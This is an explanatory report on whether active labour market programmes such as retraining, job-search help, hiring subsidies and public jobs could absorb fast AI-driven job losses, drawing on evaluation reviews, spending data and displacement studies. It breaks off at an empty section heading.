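# Can Active Labor Market Policy Absorb Rapid Job Loss from AI?

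## What active labor market policy does and what absorbing job loss would take

Active labor market policy consists of public programs that help people without work find jobs through training, job search assistance, subsidies to employers who hire, and government jobs. Economists contrast it with income support, or passive policy, such as unemployment insurance, which replaces part of a lost wage but does not by itself move anyone into work. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, Julian Jacobs likens income support to a safety net and active policy to a ladder back into stable work. Most rich countries run both, and the two depend on each other, since a laid-off bookkeeper can finish a six-month course only with some income to cover rent in the meantime.

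In the United States, the Wagner-Peyser Act of 1933 set up a national network of employment offices when about a quarter of the labor force was out of work. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 partly in response to automation, and the act paid for the training of 1.9 million people over the next decade. Most federal training money now flows through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). Many people propose the same kind of program for job losses from artificial intelligence, although those losses have not arrived on any large scale. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and economy-wide data showed no displacement by AI. The question is whether active policy could cope if AI did push large numbers of office and professional workers out of their jobs within a few years.

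### Four kinds of program

Each kind of program addresses a different reason a person might be out of work. Rachel Lipson, who advised the Biden administration on its semiconductor program, asks whether a weak entry-level job market is a problem of skills, matching, price or a lack of jobs, the newsletter Work Shift reports. The four programs correspond to these four possible causes.

Training is meant to help people whom an employer with a vacancy would turn down because they lack a skill. A course or apprenticeship teaches the skill so that the employer will hire them. This works only if the missing skill was the reason for the rejection and the job still exists when the course ends. Programs in US trials took about six months on average and prepared people to be nursing aides, IT support technicians or welders. Some were sector programs, in which employers in one high-demand industry help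 design the course, the provider screens applicants, and graduates go straight into jobs.

Job-search assistance helps match people with existing jobs. Counselors tell people about vacancies, help with applications and steer them toward work they could already do. This is cheap and quick, but it doesn't teach skills or create jobs. Many governments also put pressure on people to search. A review by the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber covers penalties for failing to search as well as other labor market programs, as CBS News noted.

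With a hiring subsidy, the government pays part of a new worker's wage for some months. This reduces the employer's risk in hiring someone new to an occupation, who is slow at first and may not work out. But employers may collect the money for people they would have hired anyway. Some employers also take eligibility for a subsidy as a sign of low productivity, according to *Time to Activate Labour Market Policies* (2025), a brief from TUAC, which represents trade unions at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries.

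Public employment addresses a lack of jobs by creating them. A city or ministry hires people directly, so they don't have to wait for a private vacancy. Programs range from short relief projects to a job guarantee, a standing public offer of a paid job to anyone in an eligible group who wants one. Evaluators usually ask whether participants later hold ordinary jobs, and TUAC reports that public works do worst of the four by that measure. A government that wants people in paid work during a slump may reasonably care more about the job itself than about what participants do afterward.

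### What governments spend

OECD countries spend an average of 0.41 percent of GDP on active policy, according to OECD's *Employment services*. In 2023, Denmark spent the most, about 1.5 percent, and the United States spent less than 0.1 percent. Sweden spent 0.93 percent that year, according to TUAC. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's *Public expenditure on labour market programmes as a percentage of GDP* (2026) uses OECD data to break down 2022 spending by program.

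| Percent of GDP, 2022 | United States | Sweden | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment services and administration | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Training | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Hiring subsidies and similar incentives | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Sheltered and supported jobs, rehabilitation | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Direct job creation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Start-up incentives | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
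| **All active policy** | **0.08** | **0.99** | **1.51** |
| **Income support, including early retirement** | **0.11** | **0.26** | **0.64** |

Much of Denmark's lead comes from spending on sheltered and supported work and rehabilitation, which mainly serve people with disabilities or a reduced capacity to work. Without that spending, Denmark spent 0.63 percent of GDP, Sweden 0.77 percent and the United States 0.06 percent. These figures are more relevant to a laid-off paralegal in good health. None of the three countries spent a measurable amount on direct job creation, and the highest figure among the 17 countries in the JILPT data was South Korea's 0.14 percent. Most countries would have to build a large public jobs program almost from nothing.

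Spending on these programs has also been shrinking. Sweden, long the model for this kind of policy, spent 2.7 percent of GDP on it in 1992, and its spending on training fell from almost 1 percent of GDP that year to 0.06 percent in 2022. Part of any such fall reflects lower unemployment, since fewer people need places. TUAC adjusts for this by dividing each year's spending by the unemployment rate. On that measure, the OECD average barely changed between 2005 and 2019 and rose only slightly in 2020 and 2021, although unadjusted spending rose sharply during the pandemic. So budgets grew when unemployment surged, but roughly in step with the number of people needing help.

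### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose 100 people finish a training program, and 62 of them have jobs a year later. Some of the 62 would have found work without the program. We can estimate how many by looking at similar people who did not take part. If 60 out of 100 of those nonparticipants also have jobs, the program's employment effect is 2 percentage points.

Official statistics often report only how many participants found work. About 70 percent of participants in WIOA's core programs had jobs in the second and fourth quarters after leaving, but Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, points out that nobody compares them with a control group. Without that comparison, the figure could reflect a good program, a strong labor market, or unusually motivated participants.

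The best remedy is a lottery, in which researchers give places to some applicants at random and follow both groups. Any lasting difference between the groups then comes from the offer or from chance. Where a lottery is impossible, researchers use matching. In Jacobs's example, they would compare 10,000 middle-aged men from rural districts who retrained with 10,000 men who had the same recorded traits but did not retrain. Matching can't account for traits missing from the records, which probably include motivation.

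In a trial with 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce an employment gap of seven percentage points or more about one time in three. Reliably detecting a two-point effect takes roughly 9,000 people in each group, so a small trial that finds "no significant effect" has not ruled one out. Reviewers therefore pool many trials. In *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic economist Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 randomized US studies and found that the offer of a training place raises employment by two to three percentage points on average.

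Some people who are offered a place never attend, which lowers the average gain for everyone offered one. If 80 of 100 people attend and the whole group gains two points on average, those who attended gained 2.5 points, assuming that the offer did nothing for the other 20 and that nobody in the comparison group got into the program another way. The lower number is usually the right one for a government planning a program, because it too can only offer places.

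The estimated effect of a program on employment depends on when it is measured, so an estimate is of little use without a date. One reason is lock-in, the fall in job-finding while a person is busy in a program. Three months into a course, perhaps 20 of 100 trainees have jobs, against 35 of 100 in the comparison group, an effect of minus 15 percentage points. A year or two later, the effect of the same course may be plus 2 points.

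Crowding out happens when participants take jobs that non-participants would otherwise have had. Much of the literature calls this a "displacement effect", which is easy to confuse with job displacement, the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the work done. A lottery cannot detect crowding out if both groups are competing for the same vacancies, and it can even make one group's loss look like a program success. Suppose 61 of the 100 people in each group would have found work without the program, and the program helps one trainee get a job that a member of the comparison group would have had. Then 62 trainees and 60 people in the comparison group find work. The measured effect is 2 points, but the total number of people in work is still 122. How often this happens depends heavily on the program's scale and the state of the labor market.

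### Absorption and its three tests

Absorption here means that displaced people return to paid work about as fast as others lose it, so that joblessness does not keep rising. This applies regardless of pay, so a financial analyst who becomes a nursing assistant counts as absorbed. Whether that outcome is tolerable is a separate question, but a relevant one, since around 40 percent of WIOA trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs, according to work by David Deming and colleagues that Jacobs cites.

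Suppose 200,000 people lose their jobs each month and 200,000 jobless people start new ones, so unemployment stays constant. If monthly losses rise to 250,000 and hiring doesn't change, the number of jobless people grows by 50,000 a month, or 600,000 a year. To prevent that growth, programs would have to add 600,000 hires a year. The number of hires a program adds is roughly its number of participants multiplied by its effect on their employment rate. A government would therefore have to enroll 30 million people a year if programs raised that rate by two percentage points, or 3 million if they raised it by twenty.

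Any active labor market policy can be judged on size, delay and reach. Size is its effect on employment, net of crowding out where estimates exist. Delay is the time before the effect appears, and reach is the number of people a program can take in. A strong result on one measure does not make up for a very poor result on another. An excellent course with 500 places has almost no effect on national unemployment, and a huge program comes too late to absorb a wave of layoffs if its participants finish three years afterward.

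The delay before active programs help workers includes more than the length of a course. Governments first need time to build or rebuild the service. Once programs are running, their effects grow over the medium term, driven largely by training, according to a 2018 review of 207 studies by Card, Kluve and Weber. Finland decided in 2021 to hand its employment services to municipalities and made the switch in January 2025. In the first year, some municipalities could not deliver the full service, and staff and money ran short, according to OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026). Finland was reorganizing its services in a weak labor market, and adding places to a working system should be faster, but its experience gives some idea of how long public employment services take to change.

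US programs currently reach few people. About 500,000 people a year take part in WIOA's streams for low-income adults and dislocated workers, and about 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, which cost around $500 million in total. That is $2,500 per person, compared with about $13,000 in the programs covered by the Roodman and Massenkoff review. Even if the vouchers worked as well as those programs and raised employment by two percentage points, they would put only 4,000 more people in work each year. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the long-running US program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, failed to reach many of the people it was meant for (Equitable Growth 2026). Among 75 countries, only 38 percent offer the full range of income support and labor market programs through their public employment services, according to *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to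 labour market shocks* (2026) from WAPES, the world association of such services.

Training and job-search help can fill existing vacancies sooner or with better candidates, but they do not create new ones. Hiring subsidies create some by making extra staff cheaper. Only public employment creates jobs directly. If AI reduced the total number of jobs on offer, training and job-search help would mostly change who gets the remaining ones.

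Jobs are available for now, but displaced workers may not be able to fill them. The OECD's yearly *Employment Outlook* (2026) describes record employment rates in many member countries and shortages that persist even as labor markets ease, and TUAC expects the worst shortages in health and elderly care. But the OECD finds that after a regional economy recovers from a shock, the new jobs are typically in different activities and go to recent arrivals and new entrants, while most displaced workers neither move away nor fit the jobs available locally. Vacancies can absorb displaced workers only if they match those workers' locations and skills.

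### Why training is the popular answer, and why people argue about it

Retraining is the most popular policy option for AI job loss, according to Anthropic. Economists, AI experts and the general public all favor it. So do groups that usually disagree. TUAC wants governments to spend more on training, and Business at OECD's *Closing the skills gap crucial to the business community* (2026) makes a similar plea on behalf of employers. Retraining has broad appeal because it offers workers a new occupation and employers skilled staff, without permanent benefits or a larger public payroll. But Jacobs observes that retraining appears throughout policy papers on AI, typically without a description of the program or who would run it.

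Much of the disagreement over the evidence comes from people answering different questions. TUAC sees strong empirical support based on the benefit to a typical participant, often someone with few skills or a long spell out of work. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported a similarly hopeful study, in which displaced workers earned more after training, though the gain was smaller for those who aimed at occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks. Roodman and Massenkoff accept that the average gain is real, so their position is compatible with TUAC's, but they consider the whole economy and conclude that effects this small "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

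Most of the trials followed low-income and young jobseekers, and nobody knows how far the results apply to a forty-five-year-old insurance underwriter, who has better study habits than the typical trainee and a much higher salary to recover. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, judge that US programs can help vulnerable people get back to a baseline wage but are poorly equipped for large moves between industries, which rapid AI displacement would require.

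## How fast AI could displace workers, and what job loss costs them

The most detailed evidence on AI's effect on American jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these clients, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared how employment in each group changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

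The study found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure combines these changes: young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths is 19 percent lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three. This shortfall was 15 percent in data through July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

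AI would explain some features of the pattern well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over from those where they mostly get help with them. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but held steady or rose in the second. Base pay has hardly diverged.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

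The gap shrinks in some of the study's checks. In the simplest regression, young workers in the most exposed occupations are 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points. It is hard to know which number is better. The adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach. Or it may remove the effect of something else that hurt young graduates in particular, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

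Timing is another problem for the claim that AI is to blame. Hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT came out. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, calls the claim "flawed" on grounds like these. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, replies that interest rates are a poor explanation for a decline that falls so heavily on beginners. Their later revision supports this, since adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap unchanged. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and then fell. Interest rates may well have started the decline, but they don't explain why it has continued.

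The criticism I would weigh most heavily comes from government data.

 

Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers reached 13 points in the ADP sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey it was about 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points) but differ in education, health care and public administration. Some of the difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, and some may come from young people moving to employers outside the ADP sample. The evidence is fairly good that beginners have lost ground in office industries, but weak that a 19 percent shortfall holds for the whole country.

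Other evidence also suggests a small effect so far. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and 2026 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also found a link between exposure and job declines only for younger workers.

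The effects found in Scandinavia are smaller. Employment of Swedes aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 1.6 percent for women and 0.7 percent for men, according to an article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In a large Danish study described by SIEPR, firms that adopted AI rearranged their employees' tasks without changing employment, hours or earnings.

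### The November jobs report

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell, from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes this to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by 900,000 over the same year, to 6.9 million (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Together, these figures imply that roughly as many people had jobs as a year earlier.

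An aging population and lower immigration probably explain much of this, and some economists read the report as a sign of full employment. But a low unemployment rate is weak reassurance, especially about young people. It counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work, as Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* points out, so a graduate who gives up searching is no longer counted.

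The report shows that health care, the usual destination for retraining, added 17,000 jobs, compared with a monthly average of 30,000 over the previous year. Insurance, which employs many clerks in jobs highly exposed to AI, has shrunk for 13 months in a row. Both figures matter for plans to move office workers into other fields, but neither is evidence about AI by itself.

### Why it matters that the losses come through hiring

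An occupation can shrink because employers dismiss people or stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in AI-exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before 2022, and that this drop was at least as large as the one among young workers in less exposed jobs. The gap between the two groups came from hiring. In California, however, another team found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

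If AI reduces employment mainly by slowing hiring, many of the people it harms will never have lost a job. For example, a 23-year-old might find no openings for the kind of claims trainee job an insurer would have given her in 2022. Because she wasn't laid off, she doesn't qualify for programs for dislocated workers. She also has no previous wage for a government to insure and usually too little work history to claim unemployment benefits. Programs open to any jobseeker can still help her, but she won't appear in the layoff counts that might prompt a government to expand them. She may also earn less for years, as people who graduate into recessions can.

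Rules that make dismissal harder would not help her either. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah 2026) simulates a small labor market in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. When AI cost 70 percent of a human wage, about 12 of 300 people ended up without work because of it. When dismissals were effectively banned, 5 still did, because AI filled openings that would have gone to people. The simulation's parameters are invented, so its results are not estimates for real labor markets, but it illustrates how AI can cause job loss without layoffs.

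### Three speeds

SIEPR notes that a transformation over three years poses a very different policy problem from one over twenty. To compare speeds, suppose that AI eventually removes 10 million American jobs on top of ordinary turnover, equal to just under 6 percent of the labor force. This round number is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Speed | Time to lose 10 million jobs | Jobs lost per year | Who expects something like it |
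|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 years | 500,000 | People who see AI as a "normal technology" |
| Fast | 5 years | 2 million | Dario Amodei, on entry-level office jobs |
| Very fast | 2 years | 5 million | Jack Dorsey, and others who expect upheaval by 2027 |

The case for slow displacement is historical. Businesses bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the measurable gains arrived only in the late 1990s, after firms had reorganized and retrained. Mainstream forecasts for 2027 are consistent with slow change or none. Carbonaro reports that professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Fed in the fourth quarter of 2026 expect unemployment to average 4.3 percent in 2027. J.P. Morgan expects about 4.1 percent and the Congressional Budget Office 4.5 percent. These forecasts cover only one year, so they don't rule out a sharp acceleration in 2028.

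Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*. SIEPR reports that Amodei has also warned of 20 percent unemployment. That would mean about 27 million more unemployed people than today. Even spread over five years, that is more than 5 million a year, so this part of his forecast fits the very fast speed.

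Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. He said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion "within the next year" (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026, *The AI Layoff Trap*). Nine months later, national figures showed no such wave of layoffs. An executive's account of layoffs also deserves some suspicion because, according to a Brookings analysis, a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for job cuts than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

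So far, the data suggest displacement no faster than the slow speed. They are a limited guide to the next few years because the ADP records stop in June 2026 and mostly reflect what firms did with earlier, weaker models. Brookings notes that all current research has this limit, since even a solid finding about today's systems can quickly become obsolete.

### The China shock as a yardstick

The surge of Chinese imports after 1999 is the best-studied recent case of rapid job loss in the United States. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that it eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, or slightly under 200,000 a year. Even the slow speed in the table is more than twice that rate, and the very fast speed is at least 25 times as high.

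Import competition leveled off around 2010, but Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the share of people in work was still depressed in the hardest-hit areas in 2019, the last year they studied. The competition also changed how people in those areas voted.

AI job loss would probably spread more evenly than job loss from Chinese imports, which hit towns that depended on one or two factories, because every city has clerks and administrators. Brookings finds this somewhat encouraging, since people who lose office jobs might find other work nearby. But a furniture worker in North Carolina could at least in principle move to a region that Chinese imports had not affected, whereas a nationwide fall in demand for office work would leave few such places. How much the even spread helps displaced workers therefore depends on how many other local jobs AI leaves intact.

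### What displaced workers lose

Every two years the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys people who have lost a job they had held for at least three years. In January 2024, when the labor market was strong, about two-thirds of those who had lost such a job in the previous three years were working again. Some of the rest had retired or stopped looking.

Finding a new job usually doesn't restore a laid-off worker's old income. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their employers ran into trouble in the early 1980s. In the long term, these workers earned an average of 25 percent less per year than similar people who kept their jobs. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter later added up losses over twenty years for men with at least three years in the job. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs while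 national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 percent.

Because of that doubling, each displaced worker would lose more if AI displaced people very quickly. A slow wave would leave people looking for work in a labor market like today's, but a very fast one would itself push unemployment above 8 percent, with many more people competing for jobs at the same time.

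Earnings losses also vary between countries. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues applied one method to seven European countries and found losses about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, where they were smallest. Most of the difference came from how likely people were to find work again. Denmark and Sweden spend heavily on active policy, but they also differ from southern Europe in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the spending is the reason.

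Research on who loses most from displacement gives a mixed picture for office workers. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews dozens of studies, which show that older workers clearly do worse. In one, Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44, and in another, older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. The studies conflict on education. One American study found that displaced workers with bachelor's degrees took wage cuts of 20 percent, compared with 3 percent for high school dropouts, presumably because more of the graduates' pay depended on knowledge specific to their old employer. A Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

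Displaced workers who moved into more skilled jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved into less skilled jobs never did. On this evidence, a paralegal who becomes a home health aide would probably never catch up.

### Who is in a position to adapt

Manning and Aguirre, who work at the research organization GovAI, built an index of how well workers in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. It has four components:

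- **Savings.** The median worker's liquid wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
- **Transferable skills.** How closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of every other occupation, with more weight on occupations that employ many people or that the government expects to grow.
- **Location.** How dense the job markets are where people in the occupation tend to live.
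- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They measure how far each occupation lies from the average on each component, average the four results with equal weight, and convert that average into a percentile. An occupation at 0.75 has more capacity to adapt than the occupations of three-quarters of American workers.

Manning and Aguirre find that occupations with more AI exposure tend to have more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of about 0.5 in their January 2026 draft. In the latest version, a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research book, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter have above-median capacity. Another 3.3 million workers, 2.5 percent of the total, combine high exposure with low capacity. Most are clerks, secretaries and assistants. In the January draft, financial analysts ranked at the 99th percentile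 for capacity and general office clerks at the 22nd.

The January draft put the vulnerable group at 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent. The chapter covers 300 occupations instead of 356, but its count of highly exposed workers fell only from 37.1 million to 34.7 million, while the vulnerable group shrank by nearly half. Because the estimate changed so much between two versions of the same study, it is best treated as a rough guide to the group's size.

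Professionals may be less safe than they look. Of the four components, savings correlate most strongly with AI exposure, at 0.59, while skill transferability correlates much more weakly, at 0.23. Savings let people search for longer and keep paying the mortgage, but Manning and Aguirre acknowledge limited evidence that this leads to better-paid jobs. Much of the measured advantage of analysts and managers is therefore an ability to endure unemployment, which is useful but does little to move them into new jobs.

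The index also assumes that the rest of the economy stays roughly as it was. An accountant's skills transfer well to financial analysis, but this doesn't help if AI takes over both jobs at once. Manning and Aguirre raise this problem and note that displaced clerks could crowd into child care and change conditions there. Their index is most reliable at the slow speed, where one occupation shrinks while similar occupations keep hiring, and least reliable at the very fast speed.

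### Why firms might automate faster than suits them

Workers are also customers, so mass layoffs could destroy firms' own markets. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a mathematical model to show why competing firms would not hold back before that happened.

Suppose ten firms each pay 100 per job, and AI can do the same work for 30, so automating a job saves 70 before integration costs. Those costs are low for the first jobs but rise with each one, reaching 100 for the last. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what the ten firms sell. Each lost job therefore cuts workers' income by 70 and the firms' combined sales by 35.

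The firm that cut the job bears only 3.5 of the 35 in lost sales, and its nine rivals bear the rest. It therefore keeps automating until the next job would cost 66.5 to integrate, which happens when it has automated 66.5 percent of its jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full 35 and stop at 35 percent. In symbols, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while the group would choose (s − ℓ)/k, where s is the saving per job, N the number of firms, k the difficulty of integration and ℓ the total sales lost per job. Competition also lowers the owners' profits. Automation adds about 6 per original job to profits if the firms coordinate, but only about 1 if they compete.

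Even a firm that knows all this does best by automating 66.5 percent, whatever the others do. Every firm would therefore have a reason to break a promise of mutual restraint. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage.

The size of the problem depends on what displaced workers earn afterward. Keeping everything else in the example the same:

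| Share of lost wages replaced | Jobs each firm automates | Jobs the firms would automate together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 20% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% |
| 75% | 68.75% | 57.5% |

The last row corresponds to the 25 percent long-run loss in the Pennsylvania study. In the first row, the ten firms end up with lower profits than if none had automated. Higher replacement slightly speeds up each firm's automation but makes the result much less harmful. Retraining can narrow the gap by raising what displaced workers earn, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that it can't close it. They favor a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose from the firm's decision, 31.5 in this example, with the revenue available to pay for retraining.

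The argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how much spending falls when workers lose their jobs. A law firm's former paralegals buy very little from law firms, so the assumption that workers spend half their income on their employers' products is reasonable only if the ten firms represent a large part of the economy. Families also cut their spending by less than the income they lose, by just 30 percent of the loss in a Danish study that Manning and Aguirre cite. A central bank or a government could replace some of the missing demand as well. The basic model also leaves out any new kinds of work that AI creates, and new work is the reason earlier waves of automation ended with more jobs. New work takes time to appear, though, and the faster the layoffs come, the longer displaced workers would have to wait for it on reduced incomes.

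## Retraining: how large the gains are and when they arrive

Training takes people out of the job market before it helps them back in. Suppose an insurer lays off a claims clerk in January. She goes to an American Job Center, a local office that delivers WIOA services. Staff there check that she qualifies as a dislocated worker, test her reading and math, and go through the occupations that are hiring. Jacobs describes the same steps for a laid-off car-parts worker. If the center offers her a voucher, she has to choose among about 75,000 WIOA-funded courses from some 7,000 providers. With luck, she starts her course in March.

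A laid-off worker who takes a retraining course from March to September hardly looks for work during those months. Her former colleagues do, and several of them have jobs by the time she finishes. She starts searching in the fall with a certificate but no experience in her new field. For a while she is still behind where she would have been without the course, and she gets ahead only if it taught her something that employers will pay for.

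Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, cite work by Martin Biewen and colleagues on German training courses that lasted 226 days on average. Among men who enrolled after one to three months without work, trainees were no more likely than similar men to have a job about a year after the course. About two years after it, they were 5 percentage points more likely, though the margin of error includes zero. That was nearly three years after they lost their jobs, counting the wait and the course. Men who enrolled after seven to twelve months of unemployment gained about 9 points.

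Trainees also lose work because they spend less time looking for jobs during the course. If the employment rate of 100 trainees is 15 points below the comparison group's throughout a six-month course, they lose 90 months of work between them. If their employment rate is then 3 points higher than the comparison group's, they gain 36 months of work a year and need two and a half years after the course to make up the loss. With a 2-point gain, they need nearly four years. The initial loss is smaller in a slump, because fewer people in the comparison group find jobs.

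### The average across 207 studies

Card and colleagues' 2018 review collected 857 estimates from 207 evaluations. Each estimate covers one kind of program, one group of participants and one date. About half concern training, and the rest cover job-search assistance, subsidized private jobs, public jobs and mixtures of these. Germany accounts for 253 of the estimates, Denmark for 115 and the United States for only 57.

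| Time since the program ended | Mean effect on employment (points) | Median effect (points) | Share of estimates significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1 year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 1 to 2 years | 5.4 | 3.0 | 52% |
| More than 2 years | 8.7 | 4.9 | 61% |

The last column also includes studies that measured outcomes other than employment, such as earnings or how quickly people left benefits. Card and colleagues summarize the effects on employment as 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year, 3 to 5 in the second and 5 to 12 after that. For comparison, American men with a two-year college degree are about 10 points more likely to have a job than men who stopped at high school. In the first year, 18 percent of the estimates were significantly negative, as one would expect if lock-in temporarily leaves some participants behind.

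The bottom row of the table overstates the gain from a typical program. A few programs with very large effects pull the mean well above the median, and only about one estimate in six measures effects beyond two years. When Card and colleagues followed the same program and the same participants over time, the effect rose between the first year and the second and then, on average, stayed level. Most of the increase from 5.4 to 8.7 therefore probably comes from the last row covering a different mix of programs. A safer estimate is a gain of 3 to 5 points, reached in the second year after the course.

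Training accounted for the rise between the first and second years. Job-search assistance had about the same effect early and late, as one would expect, since it teaches no new skills. Subsidized private jobs seemed to improve with time in comparisons between programs, but not when a single program was followed over time. Public jobs did poorly at every date. Courses longer than nine months did no better than shorter ones, so a bigger investment per person may not produce a bigger effect.

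Effects were larger for the long-term unemployed and smaller for young and older workers. They were also 4 to 5 points larger for women, but this difference comes from a minority of programs with very large effects, and programs for women were not clearly more likely to succeed. These results are only partly encouraging for office workers. Most clerks and secretaries are women, but newly laid-off people with a recent work record are not the group that training has helped most, and older workers both lose more from displacement and gain less from programs.

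Programs may work better when the economy is weak. In data from Denmark, France, Germany and the United States, program effects were about 10 points larger when economic growth was 3 points lower. Employers may be choosier when applicants are plentiful, so a trained applicant stands out more. But Germany supplies 147 of the 200 estimates behind this result, and German programs from the slow years of the early 2000s drive most of it. In the full set of countries, the link with growth is only marginally significant, and the link with unemployment could be due to chance. Programs also had larger effects in short downturns than in long ones. And AI might speed up economic growth while it cuts jobs, in which case a pattern tied to slow growth would not be a useful guide.

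Reviews like this one can overstate the gains if researchers publish successes and shelve failures. Card and colleagues found no sign of this bias, which usually shows up as many small, imprecise studies with large positive results. They did find that precise studies of similar programs produced widely different results. The gains therefore depend heavily on how or where a course is run, in ways that its type and length don't capture.

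### Fifty-six American trials

Roodman and Massenkoff asked a narrower question in the review that Anthropic published in August 2026. Their average covers only randomized US trials run since 1973, though they also considered a handful of European experiments. They focused on stand-alone courses and left out apprenticeships and community colleges. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, extracted the details of each study. Anthropic has a stake in the subject because its products may displace some workers, though the conclusion that retraining would fall short does not obviously benefit the company.

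Anthropic's summary reports a gain of 2 to 3 percentage points in employment and about $1,000 a year in extra earnings for each person offered a place, while Work Shift reports about 2 points and $800. Much of the difference probably comes from when the results were measured. *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, gives more detailed figures from the full report. It puts the employment gain from programs built mainly around training at 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in the third to fifth, so an already modest gain shrank by more than a third.

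Part of the earnings gain is probably better pay or longer hours for people who would have found work anyway. This helps them but doesn't raise employment. If the gain of $1,000 a year per person came entirely from 2.5 extra workers in every hundred, each of them would have to earn $40,000. The other pair of figures, $800 and 2 points, implies the same wage. But nursing assistants, one of the most common occupations for WIOA trainees, earn less than $25,000 a year, according to Jacobs.

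Offering 100 people a place in a retraining program costs about $1.3 million and puts 2 or 3 more of them in work. The Stochastic Parrot gives the discounted lifetime gain in earnings as $14,146 per person, slightly more than the $13,000 cost, and the government gets back more than half of its outlay through taxes and lower benefit payments. These are averages, and some programs failed. Work Shift reports that Job Corps, the big federal program for disadvantaged young people, had essentially no effect.

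### Why the two reviews part ways

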